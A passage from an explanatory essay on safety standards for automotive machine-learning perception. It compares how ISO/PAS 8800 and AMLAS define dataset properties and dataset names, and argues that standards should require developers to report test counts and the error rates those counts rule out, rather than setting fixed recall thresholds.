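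The entry for ISO/PAS 8800 follows the account by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, who list nine properties of a safe dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Hawkins illustrates the same specification with the four properties from AMLAS. A dataset with images of every combination of conditions could meet Hawkins's requirement for completeness but be incomplete under the nine-property account if half of the images had no record of the time or place.

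The names of the datasets cause similar trouble. In AMLAS, developers train models on the "development data". Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues use "development dataset" for the data used to adjust and compare models (internal test data in AMLAS, validation data in the AI Act). A supplier who promised 500 night-time pedestrians in the "development data" might therefore provide them for adjusting and comparing models when the customer wanted them for training. Contracts and safety cases should define each dataset by its use.

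### Who should set the thresholds?

ISO's reason for leaving thresholds to developers is sound but incomplete. The recall a detector needs depends on the rest of the car, so a single threshold would be too strict for some cars and too lax for others. Setting one in a standard might also discourage developers from exceeding it.

But the lack of numbers is a problem, because developers borrow them from wherever they can find them. SMIRK's 93% came from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance, and developers could easily adopt the limits in the Qualcomm papers and the BSI guide in the same way. A small company may have no other starting point. A practitioner interviewed by Heyn and colleagues wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, and the answer isn't in any of the documents described here.

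Standards could close part of this gap without setting a required recall. They could require developers to state, for each important condition, how many independent cases they tested, how many the detector got wrong, and what error rate those results rule out at a given confidence. For Ego, one miss among 93 pedestrians at night would support a recall of 95%, while no misses among 20 pedestrians would support only about 86%. The vehicle's engineers could then decide whether that was enough for the streets where they wanted the car to drive.
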